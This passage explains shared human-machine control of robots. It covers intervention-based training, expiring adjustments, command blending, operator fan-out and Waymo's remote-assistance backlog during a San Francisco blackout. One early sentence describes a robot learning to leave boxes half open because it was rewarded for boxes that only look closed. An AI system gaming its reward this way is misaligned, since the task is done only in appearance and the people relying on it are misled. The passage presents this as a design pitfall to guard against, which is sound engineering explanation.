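*SurgeCount* (2026) applies this to a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges. The researchers run the current version of the software, and when the robot begins to fail, an operator steers it back to a position from which it can recover. They discard the failing movements, add the operator's short correction to the original demonstrations, and continue training the same model on the combined set, so the corrections affect every later job.

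Other methods differ mainly in what they do with the robot's failures. HG-DAgger, from 2019, lets the person decide when to take over and teaches the robot to copy what the person did while in control. HIL-SERL, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2024, adds trial and error. The robot practises on real equipment and gets a reward for success, so it learns from its own failed attempts as well as from the person's help. Recap, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence in 2025, applies a similar approach to large vision-language-action models. It estimates whether each action made success more or less likely than expected, and trains the model to prefer the actions that made it more likely.

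Keeping the failures uses more data, which matters when an operator's time is expensive. But the software then needs a reliable way to tell success from failure, and a robot rewarded for boxes that only look closed will learn to leave them half open. Copying only the rescues avoids this problem, but assumes that the rescues are good.

A success rate for any of these methods means little without the amount of help the robot received. If a robot finishes 95 of 100 jobs but an operator rescued 30 of them, it might have finished only 65 without her. At 20 seconds per rescue, she spent ten minutes steering, plus the time she spent watching, which is usually longer. A drop in rescues doesn't prove that the robot has learned, because the operator may have stopped paying attention. The best check is to have the robot do a set of jobs without help, somewhere failure is harmless.

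### How a good fix teaches the wrong lesson

A correction that suits the immediate situation can be wrong as a general rule. Suppose a hospital robot keeps meeting a trolley parked on the left of a corridor, and a porter steers the robot to the right each time. If the robot learns to always keep right, it will be in the way of the patients' doors long after the trolley has gone.

Corrections can also hide a fault. If a gripper is bent two centimetres to the right, workers will nudge it left before every grasp, and the software will learn to aim left. The machine then seems fine until a technician straightens the gripper and it starts missing by two centimetres to the left. If the workers had reported the nudges, someone would have found the bent gripper earlier.

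Mistaken corrections are even worse. If software had learned from every intervention in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, it would also have learned from the novices' bad waypoints.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) has a good way to measure such side effects. A person watches a video of a failed run and writes one sentence giving the direction, size and timing of a small extra movement. The software adds this movement for a fraction of a second, and the robot does the rest itself, without retraining. The gain is the number of failed runs the sentence fixes minus the number of successful runs it makes fail.

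Suppose a robot succeeds in 60 of 100 runs. If a one-sentence correction turns 20 of the 40 failures into successes but makes 5 of the 60 successful runs fail, the net gain is 15 successful runs. Someone who watched only videos of the failures would estimate the gain at 20. The worker who suggested the correction has usually seen only failures, because those runs prompted her to suggest it.

### Rules for temporary adjustments

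People on site need to be able to adjust a machine, because they notice things that its designers didn't foresee. But an adjustment made in a hurry shouldn't become permanent without anyone noticing, and adjustments with wider effects should be subject to stricter rules.

| Reach | Who may make it | When it expires | Test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| This motion | Whoever is supervising the machine | When the motion ends | None, if the machine's safety limits still apply |
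| This job | Whoever is supervising the machine | When the job ends | The machine shows its new plan |
| This shift | A trained worker, within a range that engineers have approved | At the end of the shift, or sooner | Engineers test the whole range in advance |
| Every later job | Someone responsible for safety who didn't request the change | At the next review | Replays of old runs, then a supervised trial |

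Anyone nearby should be able to stop the machine in a way that is safe for that machine, but not everyone should be able to change how it works. Grubert and colleagues describe a robot at a hospital bedside, where nurses, trainees, patients and relatives are talking. The robot has to distinguish a nurse's command from a teaching remark or a patient's complaint. They suggest letting everyone see who is currently in charge of the robot and what that person may change. An experienced worker could also let a trainee direct one step of a job while keeping the right to approve or interrupt it.

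The software should enforce the limits, since a tired worker can easily forget them. For most settings, it works to let anyone make a machine more cautious and to restrict only changes in the other direction. But shrinking a robot's zone could cut off its retreat, so engineers need to check both ends of the range.

Every adjustment needs an expiry time because people forget to undo things, and the next shift won't know what the last one changed. The machine should restore the old setting automatically, but not in the middle of a movement. If a robot arm is holding a load outside its old zone when the time runs out, it should put the load down and move back inside that zone before the old limit takes effect.

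The log should record who made the change, the old and new values, the reason and the expiry time. People will most want to skip the reason, but without it nobody can tell later whether a nudge to the left was because of a trolley or a bent gripper. The software can record brief pushes automatically and prompt for a reason only when the same push keeps recurring. Before the machine starts, the incoming shift should see any change still active.

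Before making an adjustment permanent, engineers should test it by replaying past successes as well as past failures, as in the calculation above. Then they can run a supervised trial where the machine works. Even 300 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. That may be enough if a failure means a dropped box, but it is far too weak if a failure could injure someone, so any change that affects people's safety also needs a calculation of what happens when someone steps into the machine's path.

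### The worker who widens the zone

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse stacks boxes behind a light curtain. Near the end of a shift, a worker finds that the last pallet is half a metre outside the arm's permitted zone, on the side next to a walkway. A forklift could move the pallet, but not for 20 minutes. She opens the settings and widens the zone by half a metre.

When an operator corrects a robotic arm during a job by letting it enter a strip it used to stay out of, she changes a setting, though she may think of it as a small correction. The arm can now enter that strip on every job until someone changes the setting back. The night cleaner, who has learned where the arm used to stop, doesn't know about the change.

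Whether the humanoid robot's zone can be widened safely depends on how far its edge is from the work cell's light curtain. If the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, and the allowance for reaching through the beams is 0.3 metres, the minimum distance is 1.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.58 metres. A curtain 1.8 metres from the old edge leaves 22 centimetres to spare. Widening the zone by 50 centimetres would reduce the distance to 1.3 metres, so someone who walked through the curtain could reach the arm before it stopped.

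Under the rules above, the software would refuse her request at full speed. It could instead offer an extra 20 centimetres, which isn't enough for this pallet, or the full 50 centimetres at a lower speed. If the arm then stops in 0.5 seconds, the minimum distance falls to 1.1 metres and the wider zone is safe, provided engineers have measured that stopping time with a full load. She accepts the lower speed, the arm finishes the pallet, and the zone returns to its old size before the cleaner arrives.

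If the engineers never tested a lower speed, the answer has to be no, and the pallet stays where it is until the forklift comes. Her manager shouldn't be able to overrule this just because the shift is behind target, since he is under the same pressure as she is. This rule will sometimes waste 20 minutes, and workers will look for ways around it if that happens every week. So if the log shows the same request three Fridays in a row, someone should find out why the pallets keep ending up in the wrong place. Painting a line on the floor for the forklift driver might solve the problem without changing the robot.

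## When person and machine steer at the same time

Most corrections last a second or two, but on some machines a person steers continuously while the software also steers. If the rescue robot is heading for a fallen beam, for example, the supervisor might push the joypad left while the software turns right. After a takeover, only her command would count. In shared control, both commands contribute to the robot's motion at the same time, and an arbitration rule determines how much each one counts.

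In shared control, the person and the machine are usually both steering, and the robot may take a path that neither of them chose. This differs from taking turns, however often control changes hands. The switchable robot that Chiou and colleagues tested had one driver at any moment, so it was always clear who was steering.

People put up with shared steering because steering alone can be very hard. A joystick moves in two or three directions, while a robot arm may have seven joints. The signals from joysticks and similar devices are also often noisy (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*). The person may be far from the machine or riding on it, as with a powered wheelchair or a forklift truck.

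### How two safe commands make an unsafe one

The simplest arbitration rule is linear blending, a weighted average:

command = a × machine's command + (1 − a) × person's command

The weight a is between 0 and 1. When a is 0.5, if the machine steers 20 degrees left and the person steers 10 degrees left, the robot goes 15 degrees left, which is probably fine.

Suppose the person steers 20 degrees to the left of the beam and the machine steers 20 degrees to the right. If right is positive, blending the two angles equally gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0. The robot drives straight at the beam, although either angle alone would have missed it.

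A different weight helps only if it clearly favors the person or the machine. If the beam takes up 10 degrees on either side of straight ahead, the robot hits it at any value of a between 0.25 and 0.75. Changing the weight gradually gives the person time to react, but if the software lowers a from 0.9 to 0.1 over one second, a is in the dangerous range for more than 0.6 seconds.

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to the order of the steps. The software settles on a single best path without considering the person, and only then averages it with her command. His alternative keeps several paths open and scores each on safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. In simplified form:

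score = machine's rating of the path × exp(−(difference from the person's command)² ÷ 2γ)

A larger γ lets the robot depart further from her command. Suppose the robot rates the right-hand path 0.6, the left-hand path 0.4 and the path into the beam almost 0. If γ is 800, the right-hand path scores 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22 because it is 40 degrees from her command. The left-hand path matches her command and keeps its 0.4, so the robot goes left.

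Trautman proves that linear blending is generally worse than his method on a combined measure of agreement, safety and efficiency. His method is designed to maximise that measure, which makes the result less decisive. Even so, software should check a blended path for obstacles before the robot follows it.

### Guessing the goal

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that the formula is simple but choosing a is hard, because the best value depends on the task, the person's skill and preferences, and the machine's uncertainty. A popular answer is to base it on how confident the software is about the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa set out this kind of blending in 2013, and it works roughly like this:

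1. The software keeps a list of possible goals, such as the objects within reach of an arm.
2. It compares the person's movements with those that would suit each goal, and gives each goal a probability.
3. It works out the best next movement towards the likeliest goal.
4. It blends this movement with the person's command, giving the machine more weight as the goal becomes more certain. Some versions use the distance to the goal instead.

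This assumes the person's goal is on the list. Suppose the supervisor is reaching for a door wedge, but the list contains only a bottle and a radio. Her movements fit both badly, but they fit the bottle ten times better than the radio. If the two started out equally likely, the software now gives the bottle a probability of 91% and pulls the arm firmly towards it.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) offers a sensible remedy. The system measures how well even the most likely goal explains the person's movements, and leaves her more control if the fit is poor. This is an improvement in cluttered places, where any list of goals will be incomplete.

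Designers can also cap the machine's share of control. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) never sets the machine's weight, a, above 0.8, so that the person always has some control. That control is still limited. If the machine steers 20 degrees right at a weight of 0.8, the person has to command 80 degrees left just to go straight.

*BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots through interventions, gives the person more control when her command differs from the machine's, when the machine is uncertain, or when she pushes harder. It sets her share of control separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, which should make it easier to lower a cup without tipping it. The method assumes that someone who disagrees strongly is probably right, which suits an expert demonstrator but could be dangerous for a person with a tremor or someone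 who has panicked.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Often the software can't identify the goal until the person has almost reached it, so a system that waits for a confident prediction gives little help. Javdani and colleagues have the robot choose the movement with the best expected outcome across all the possible goals.

Suppose the supervisor is steering a robot arm towards one of two bottles, both some way ahead. The table gives made-up costs for finishing the job after each possible movement.

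| Next movement | If she wants the left bottle | If she wants the right bottle | Average at 50/50 | Average at 90/10 for the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left | 7 | 12 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Right | 12 | 7 | 9.5 | 11.5 |

At 50/50 the arm moves forward, which helps with either bottle. Once her steering makes the left bottle 90% likely, it moves left.

The full calculation would have to account for everything the person might do later, which takes too long. Javdani and colleagues therefore use hindsight optimisation, which treats the person's goal as if it will become known after the next movement. The robot never moves just to find out the goal, but the person's steering usually reveals it anyway.

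To estimate the probabilities, the software assumes that the person mostly chooses efficient movements and steers as if nobody were helping. To calculate the costs, it assumes that she will stop steering and the robot will finish alone. These assumptions make the calculation manageable, but the second means that the arm keeps moving to the position with the lowest expected cost when she lets go, whereas with an ordinary joystick it would stop. A supervisor who lets go because she is alarmed therefore needs a separate stop button.

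### Force feedback and safety filters

Force feedback lets the machine contribute through the person's hand. A motor in the joystick or steering wheel pushes towards the software's preferred direction, and the robot follows the position of the control. A simple version acts like a spring:

force on the control = stiffness × (machine's preferred position − actual position)

With a stiffness of 0.2 newtons per degree, a disagreement of 40 degrees produces a push of 8 newtons, about the weight of a bag of sugar. Most people can resist that for a few seconds but would soon tire, and someone with a weak grip might not manage it. Even with force feedback, the control can come to rest halfway between the two directions and the machine can drive into the beam, but she can feel the disagreement while there may still be time to resolve it. She has to keep a hand on the control to feel this, and if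 the link is delayed, the push will reflect a situation that has already passed.

A safety filter leaves the person alone until she gets near a boundary. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) describes filters that check whether a command leads to an unsafe state and replace it only if it does. A gentler type limits the command gradually. For a robot approaching a wall, the rule might be:

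maximum speed towards the wall = 1 per second × (distance − 0.5 metres)

At a distance of one metre, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. The filter leaves a supervisor's request for 0.4 unchanged and reduces a request for 1.5 to 0.5.

| Method | What it assumes about the person | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed blending | Her command is close enough to the machine's to average | The average path hits an obstacle |
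| Blending by confidence | Her goal is on the list, and her movements reveal it | It helps strongly towards the wrong goal |
| Acting under uncertainty | As above, and she steers as if she had no help | It misreads someone who has adapted to the help |
| Force feedback | She can feel the force, interpret it and resist it | She is too weak or tired, or the link is slow |
| Safety filter | She steers well except near a boundary | Poor sensing puts the boundary in the wrong place |

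A safety filter is usually the best first choice if the person can already steer reasonably well, because it leaves most of her commands unchanged. It is not enough for someone who can't guide a robot arm to a bottle. In a damaged building, it may also stop the robot from pushing aside rubble when it needs to, so the supervisor needs a deliberate way to permit contact.

### A wheelchair in a narrow corridor

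In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested shared control of a wheelchair with 21 people in a university corridor. Eight whiteboards formed a zigzag course about 25 metres long, and two inflatable dummies stood in for pedestrians. Each participant made two recorded runs by joystick alone, two with the wheelchair driving itself and two with shared control.

In shared control, the software averaged its own planned path with the path implied by the person's joystick input. The more often the person used the joystick, the more weight the software gave their path. A planner then followed the combined path while trying to avoid obstacles, which guards against the problem with the beam.

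| | Joystick alone | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average time | 92.1 seconds | 72.8 seconds | 72.5 seconds |
| Joystick use | 61% | None | 14% |
| Runs that ended early after a collision | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| People who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control clearly led to fewer collisions than the autonomous mode. It also led to nine fewer collisions than the joystick alone, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.126) and could well be due to chance. Xu and colleagues' general claim that shared control "reduced collisions significantly" therefore holds only for the comparison with the autonomous mode.

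Practice could also explain some of the advantage. Everyone used the joystick first, the autonomous mode second and shared control last, so by then they had been through the course at least four times. Shared control also had the most runs that ended early after a collision, and the researchers left those runs out of the average times.

The autonomous mode was a weak baseline, with nearly four collisions per run, but the large improvement over it suggests that people can make up for a poor planner with a modest amount of steering. The study doesn't show whether wheelchair users with limited hand control could do the same. All the participants were unimpaired, which Xu and colleagues considered necessary for a first safety test, and nearly all had never used a wheelchair.

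### Better performance with less sense of control

Most people in the wheelchair study preferred shared control, but people don't always prefer the system that helps them more. Javdani and colleagues had people steer a robot arm to grasp objects, using either the researchers' new method or a standard system that predicted one goal and blended the person's commands with its own. Participants were significantly faster with the new method and used the controls less, but they tended to prefer the standard system and described a trade-off between speed and control.

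The researchers found this surprising because in earlier studies people tended to be more satisfied when they finished faster, even if they gave up some control. A likely explanation is that the new method helped before people had made their goal clear, so the arm more often moved in ways they hadn't asked for. In the wheelchair study, by contrast, people compared shared control with a mode that didn't let them steer at all.

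*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Srinivasa, Bagnell and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to people and robots working side by side. The method reached goals faster than systems that predict a goal before acting, and it led to less waiting for people and fewer collisions between person and robot. These are good reasons to use it, but a supervisor who feels she has lost control may switch the help off or fight it, and then its average performance won't matter much. Designers should therefore measure the supervisor's sense of control separately from speed and let people adjust the amount of help.

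### Fighting, feedback and hidden help

Conflict over the controls starts when the person and the machine each compensate for the other. Suppose the supervisor wants to go 20 degrees left, the machine steers 20 degrees right, and each command has a weight of 0.5. She has to command 60 degrees left to turn 20, since 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −20, with right as positive. If the software then gives her full control, the robot swings 60 degrees left before she can ease off.

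Delay makes this worse. Several wheelchair participants noticed a lag and pushed the joystick further, and the chair then turned too sharply. Xu and colleagues blame the wheelchair's hardware rather than the shared control method, but the person in the chair has to cope with both together. Software should also never hand back control abruptly while someone is pushing hard against it, because this could cause the same oversteering.

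A wrong guess about the goal can also reinforce itself. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that the supervisor wants the left bottle, so it moves the arm left. If it then treats that movement as evidence of her intention, and the movement is twice as likely if she wants the left bottle, the probability rises to 75%. Two more such steps raise it to 92%, although she hasn't touched the joystick.

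Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using only the person's inputs as evidence, not the robot's own actions. This is necessary but may not be enough. Once the arm is close to the left bottle, she may have to steer in an unusual way to get it back, and the software could misread that too. A button that means "not that one" would be a more reliable signal.

People also adapt to help they don't know about. If a wheelchair automatically steers away from door frames, its user may learn to aim less carefully, since nothing bad happens when she does. She may then hit a frame when a sensor fails. By then, the software's model of her steering is also wrong, because it is based on how she would steer without help. Showing her how much of the movement comes from the machine would help with both problems and reduce mode confusion.

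### How faulty help can move its own limits

Some shared-control systems adjust how much they help according to how hard the person is working. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) point out that faulty help changes the machine's motion and the person's reaction to it, and therefore the measurements that the software uses to limit the help. The limits can then shift with the fault and continue to allow it.

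Suppose the software permits any help that keeps the person's workload within 10% of its recent level. The workload starts at 100, and a fault raises it to 110, which becomes the new recent level. The limit is then 121, and after five such increases the workload reaches 161 without breaking the rule. If the software had instead compared the workload with that of a person working without help, the limit would have stayed at 110.

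Uzun and Yildiz propose such an unassisted baseline for a pilot controlling an aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose:

1. When the help starts, the software begins a simulation of the same pilot and aircraft without help.
2. It calculates the simulated pilot's workload from the size of the control commands and how fast they change, and sets upper and lower limits around it.
3. It also limits how far the real aircraft and pilot may depart from the simulated ones.
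4. A safety filter then permits the help that is closest to what the automation requested and stays within all the limits. No help at all is always allowed.

They tested this on a simulated F-16 fighter, first with help that worked properly and then with four faults. The table shows the change in pitch error compared with the pilot flying alone, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Automatic help | Without the filter | With the filter |
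|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from every fault that made flying worse, though reversed help still increased the error by 11%. It also removed more than half of the benefit of good help. This trade-off may be reasonable in a fighter aircraft, depending on how often the automation fails.

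The pilot was a mathematical model, and the baseline used the same model, so the software could predict exactly how the pilot would behave. It also had the pitch the pilot was trying to follow. A rescue robot's software usually has to estimate where the supervisor wants to go, and a wrong estimate would make the baseline wrong as well.

The method also requires a person who can control the machine safely without help. That is a fair assumption for a trained pilot but not for someone who needs a smart wheelchair because she keeps hitting door frames. For her, engineers could set the baseline from supervised runs in which she gets help that they have already checked, and keep that baseline fixed until the next check.

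Any system that adjusts its own help should still have at least one limit that comes from something the help cannot change. Uzun and Yildiz mention the Boeing 737 MAX, in which faulty sensor data and a fixed assignment of authority led to repeated unwanted interventions, with catastrophic results. The cause there was different because the authority did not drift, but the case shows how much damage automatic help can do when it acts on bad measurements.

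### When switching is better than blending

Blending requires the person to keep steering, which is tiring and leaves little time for anything else. In *Flip Co-op* (2025), Banik and Hovakimyan instead propose switching control between the person and the machine, so that only one is in control at a time. They treat each switch as a move in a game in which both sides try to minimise the same objective function. Their later paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), compares three options when the machine is in control: the machine keeps control, the person overrides it, or the machine requests a handover and the person accepts.

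An override can fail, as in Banik and Hovakimyan's drone test. An agreed handover always works but has a higher switching cost. In one of the paper's examples, the switching cost is 0.35 for the person and 0.2 for the machine. The table shows the average net gain if putting the person in control would save 0.6.

| Option | Override works 50% of the time | Override works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
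| Leave the machine in control | 0 | 0 |
| Person overrides | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.35 = −0.05 | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.19 |
| Agreed handover | 0.6 − 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.05 |

With these values, overriding can be the best option only if it works at least 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.2) = 64% of the time. Below that, the machine should request a handover if the gain is large enough. So the ability to request a handover is most valuable when the supervisor is least likely to step in successfully, provided that she responds to requests.

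The evidence for the method is thin. In a simulated lane-keeping task, *Flip-Team* reduced the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. But leaving the simulated human in control throughout reduced it by almost as much, 17.64%. In *Flip Co-op*'s example of a car on a bend, the machine steered in one case and the person in another, depending on the costs and other settings. A designer therefore needs realistic costs before using the method, and these are hard to measure.

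None of these papers tested switching against blending, so they don't show which works better. The choice has to rest mainly on the task.

Blending is better when the person is already steering continuously, the link is fast, and any path between the two commands is safe. For example, when guiding an arm the last few centimetres to a bottle, the person chooses the bottle and the software steadies the hand. Switching is better when the person has other work, the link is slow, or there are two good options with an obstacle between them. Switching also makes it easier to tell afterwards who was in control, though it can cause the kind of conflict that Chiou and colleagues saw when both the operator and the software could switch.

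At the fallen beam, the supervisor in the van should therefore choose "left" once rather than blend her steering with the robot's, because the delay on her link would often make her steering input out of date. The software should either follow a safe path to the left or stop and display the reason it can't. She can then let go of the joypad and look at something else.

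## How many machines one person can supervise

Once the supervisor has told the robot to go left, she can look at another robot. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise effectively. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine performs acceptably unattended, and interaction time, which is how long one episode of help takes:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

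If each robot runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can supervise 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10 robots, a number called the fan-out. She helps one robot while the other nine run, and by the time she has helped those nine, the first needs her again.

Olsen, Goodrich and Crandall developed this measure in the early 2000s. Someone has to decide what "acceptably" means by choosing how far a robot's performance may fall before it counts as needing help. Neglect time shortens as the surroundings become more complex, so the same robot can have a fan-out of 10 in a tidy warehouse and 2 in a collapsed building.

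### Waiting and regaining context

The schedule for ten robots leaves the supervisor no time to work out what each robot was doing before she helps it. If working that out takes half a minute, each episode lasts 1.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 1.5 + 1 = 7.

Robots also spend time waiting for the supervisor, so Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to interaction time in the fan-out formula. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she has lost track of it and doesn't know it needs her. If the average wait is 1.5 minutes, fan-out falls to 9 ÷ (1.5 + 1.5) + 1 = 4. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation, including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. The prediction fell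 by 36% even with highly automated drones that needed an operator only for exceptions.

The revised formula is a bit crude, because a robot waiting in the queue doesn't use up the supervisor's time. A standard queueing model shows the effect of waiting more directly. The table below assumes that each robot works for a random time, averaging 9 minutes, before it needs help, that robots need help independently of one another, and that each episode of help takes 1.5 minutes on average.

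| Robots | Time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 0.8 minutes | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.2 minutes | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 2.4 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 5.2 minutes | 5.7 |

Going from seven robots to ten adds less than one working robot and more than doubles the wait.

### What people miss

Experiments also suggest giving one person far fewer machines than the theoretical maximum. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor in the table could take five robots but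 not seven.

In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Huadong Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people steer 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots and look for victims through the robots' cameras. Performance improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve, while workload rose throughout. These robots needed a lot of direction, so the numbers don't carry over to more autonomous ones, but the decline after eight shows that adding robots can make the whole search worse.

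A simple calculation shows why supervisors miss things. Suppose a supervisor looks at each robot's picture in turn for 5 seconds, and an arm is visible for 10 seconds as a robot drives past. With three robots, she always glimpses it. With six, each round takes 30 seconds and her chance of glimpsing it is (10 + 5) ÷ 30 = 50%, and with ten it falls to 30%. A glimpse may not be enough to tell an arm from a strip of plasterboard.

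### Which machine gets help first

If the machines request help themselves, the supervisor doesn't have to scan every screen, though she depends on the robots' ability to recognise trouble. She then needs a way to choose between requests. Hoque and colleagues proposed one in 2022 with Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods for fleets that learn from the people who help them. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends the available people to the robots with the highest scores. Their main version ranks robots like this:

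1. Robots that have broken a constraint, for example by getting into a position they can't leave without a reset.
2. Robots in situations where their software is very uncertain.
3. Robots that seem likely to fail at the task.

The researchers measured the return on human effort, roughly the fleet's total success divided by the amount of human help. In simulations with 100 robots, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the methods they compared it with. They also tested it on four real robot arms pushing blocks, with two people helping remotely.

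This ranking suits a fleet whose main problem is lost output. It works less well near people, because a robot that is already stuck may be harmless while another is about to hit someone. The measure also penalizes help, which is reasonable for stacking boxes but could discourage a quick check that prevents an injury.

More recent work reduces how many things a person must track. HECTOR, fleet software from Wang and colleagues, groups robots into teams and lets the operator approve each team and its assigned tasks. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks, so an operator could follow 30 tasks instead of 80 robots. That helps with planning, but every robot can still get stuck. If help takes 30 seconds, a fan-out of 80 requires each robot to run unattended for 79 × 0.5 = 39.5 minutes. Wang and colleagues also warn that, without good ways to intervene during a mission,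 operators may have to resort to teleoperation, which scales poorly with fleet size.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) expect individual factories to run hundreds of connected humanoid robots. Their survey of research on these robots, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, lists accountable human oversight among the open problems. A demonstration that one person can assign work to 80 robots therefore does not yet show that one person can oversee them.

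### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The agents only answer requests and do not each supervise 43 cars, so this ratio is not a measure of fan-out. The fleet figure also includes any cars that are parked or charging.

The ratio doesn't measure autonomy, because it leaves out how often the cars need help. If each answer took 30 seconds, an agent supervising 43 cars would be fully occupied if each car asked a question every 21.5 minutes, but mostly idle if each asked once a day. In its letter to Senator Markey (2026), Waymo says that cars sometimes ask when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Both facts would make the number of requests, which is undisclosed, harder to interpret.

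The ratio is even less useful as a measure of safety. Waymo could raise it by improving its cars, but also by making them wait longer for answers, which would benefit no one but Waymo. The letter also says that each request goes to an agent certified for that kind of problem, so fewer than 70 people may be able to help with a given request.

Motional, another of the seven companies, gave the senator a more detailed figure. About 90% of its remote assistance sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by 2026. Without the total number of sessions, we can't tell whether the vehicles needed much less help or needed it for new problems. If the number of other sessions stayed the same, the total fell by almost 90%, but if the total stayed the same, the other sessions increased more than ninefold.

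### When requests exceed capacity

A queueing example shows the danger of a small team most clearly. Its rates are invented because Waymo hasn't published the real ones.

Suppose the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and each takes an agent 30 seconds. On average, 50 of the 70 agents are busy and almost no car has to wait. The team can answer at most 140 requests a minute, so if demand doubles to 200, the queue grows by 60 cars each minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than four minutes.

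Harder questions can cause a queue even if the number of requests stays the same. If each answer takes 45 seconds, the team can handle only 93 requests a minute, fewer than it normally receives.

The queue won't grow forever, because a stopped car can't send another request until someone answers its last one. Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road and each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes, which gives the 200 requests a minute. As cars stop, requests come in more slowly. The queue levels off when 2,100 cars are moving, because they send 140 requests a minute, which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 900 cars, nearly a third of the fleet, are stopped. A manager who sees only that the queue has stopped growing might wrongly think the worst is over.

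### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation that it is safe to go and wait for the reply. The times below come from filings with the state's utilities regulator by Waymo (2026) and the city's transport agency (SFMTA, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

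| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals and have no notable trouble with them |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car on its route delays it by 40 minutes |
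| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city gets its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

The 1,593 stops, all between noon and 11 p.m., lasted at least two minutes each, for a total of at least 53 hours. Only 829 cars were in the area that day, so some stopped more than once, but news coverage often reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) does. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and workers had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that traffic and other ordinary causes account for some of the stops.

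The city dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, including the 53-minute call, most of which the dispatcher spent on hold. Dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day because of the blackout. But the blackout can't fully explain the slow hotline, because the city had trouble reaching Waymo six months earlier. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025 without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

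Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the backlog to a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, and fewer than a quarter of those crossings involved a two-minute wait, even if every wait that long happened at a dark signal. Trouble at a small share of crossings was still enough to overwhelm the agents.

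Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests. This is a good fix for this problem because one marking can replace separate requests from hundreds of cars. But an incorrect marking could mislead hundreds at once, so a second person should confirm each marking.

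The number of agents Waymo employs matters more than where they work. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles or say when it would increase its capacity. Officials at the hearing also asked whether it mattered that many of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo's product manager said it didn't, and the extra delay from the longer connection was trivial compared with waits of several minutes.

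### When machines need help together

Fan-out and the queueing table are both calculated as if machines need help independently of one another. In the invented fleet, averaging 100 requests a minute, independent requests would exceed 140 in a minute about once in ten days and practically never reach 200. The blackout made such a surge possible because it gave hundreds of cars the same problem in one afternoon.

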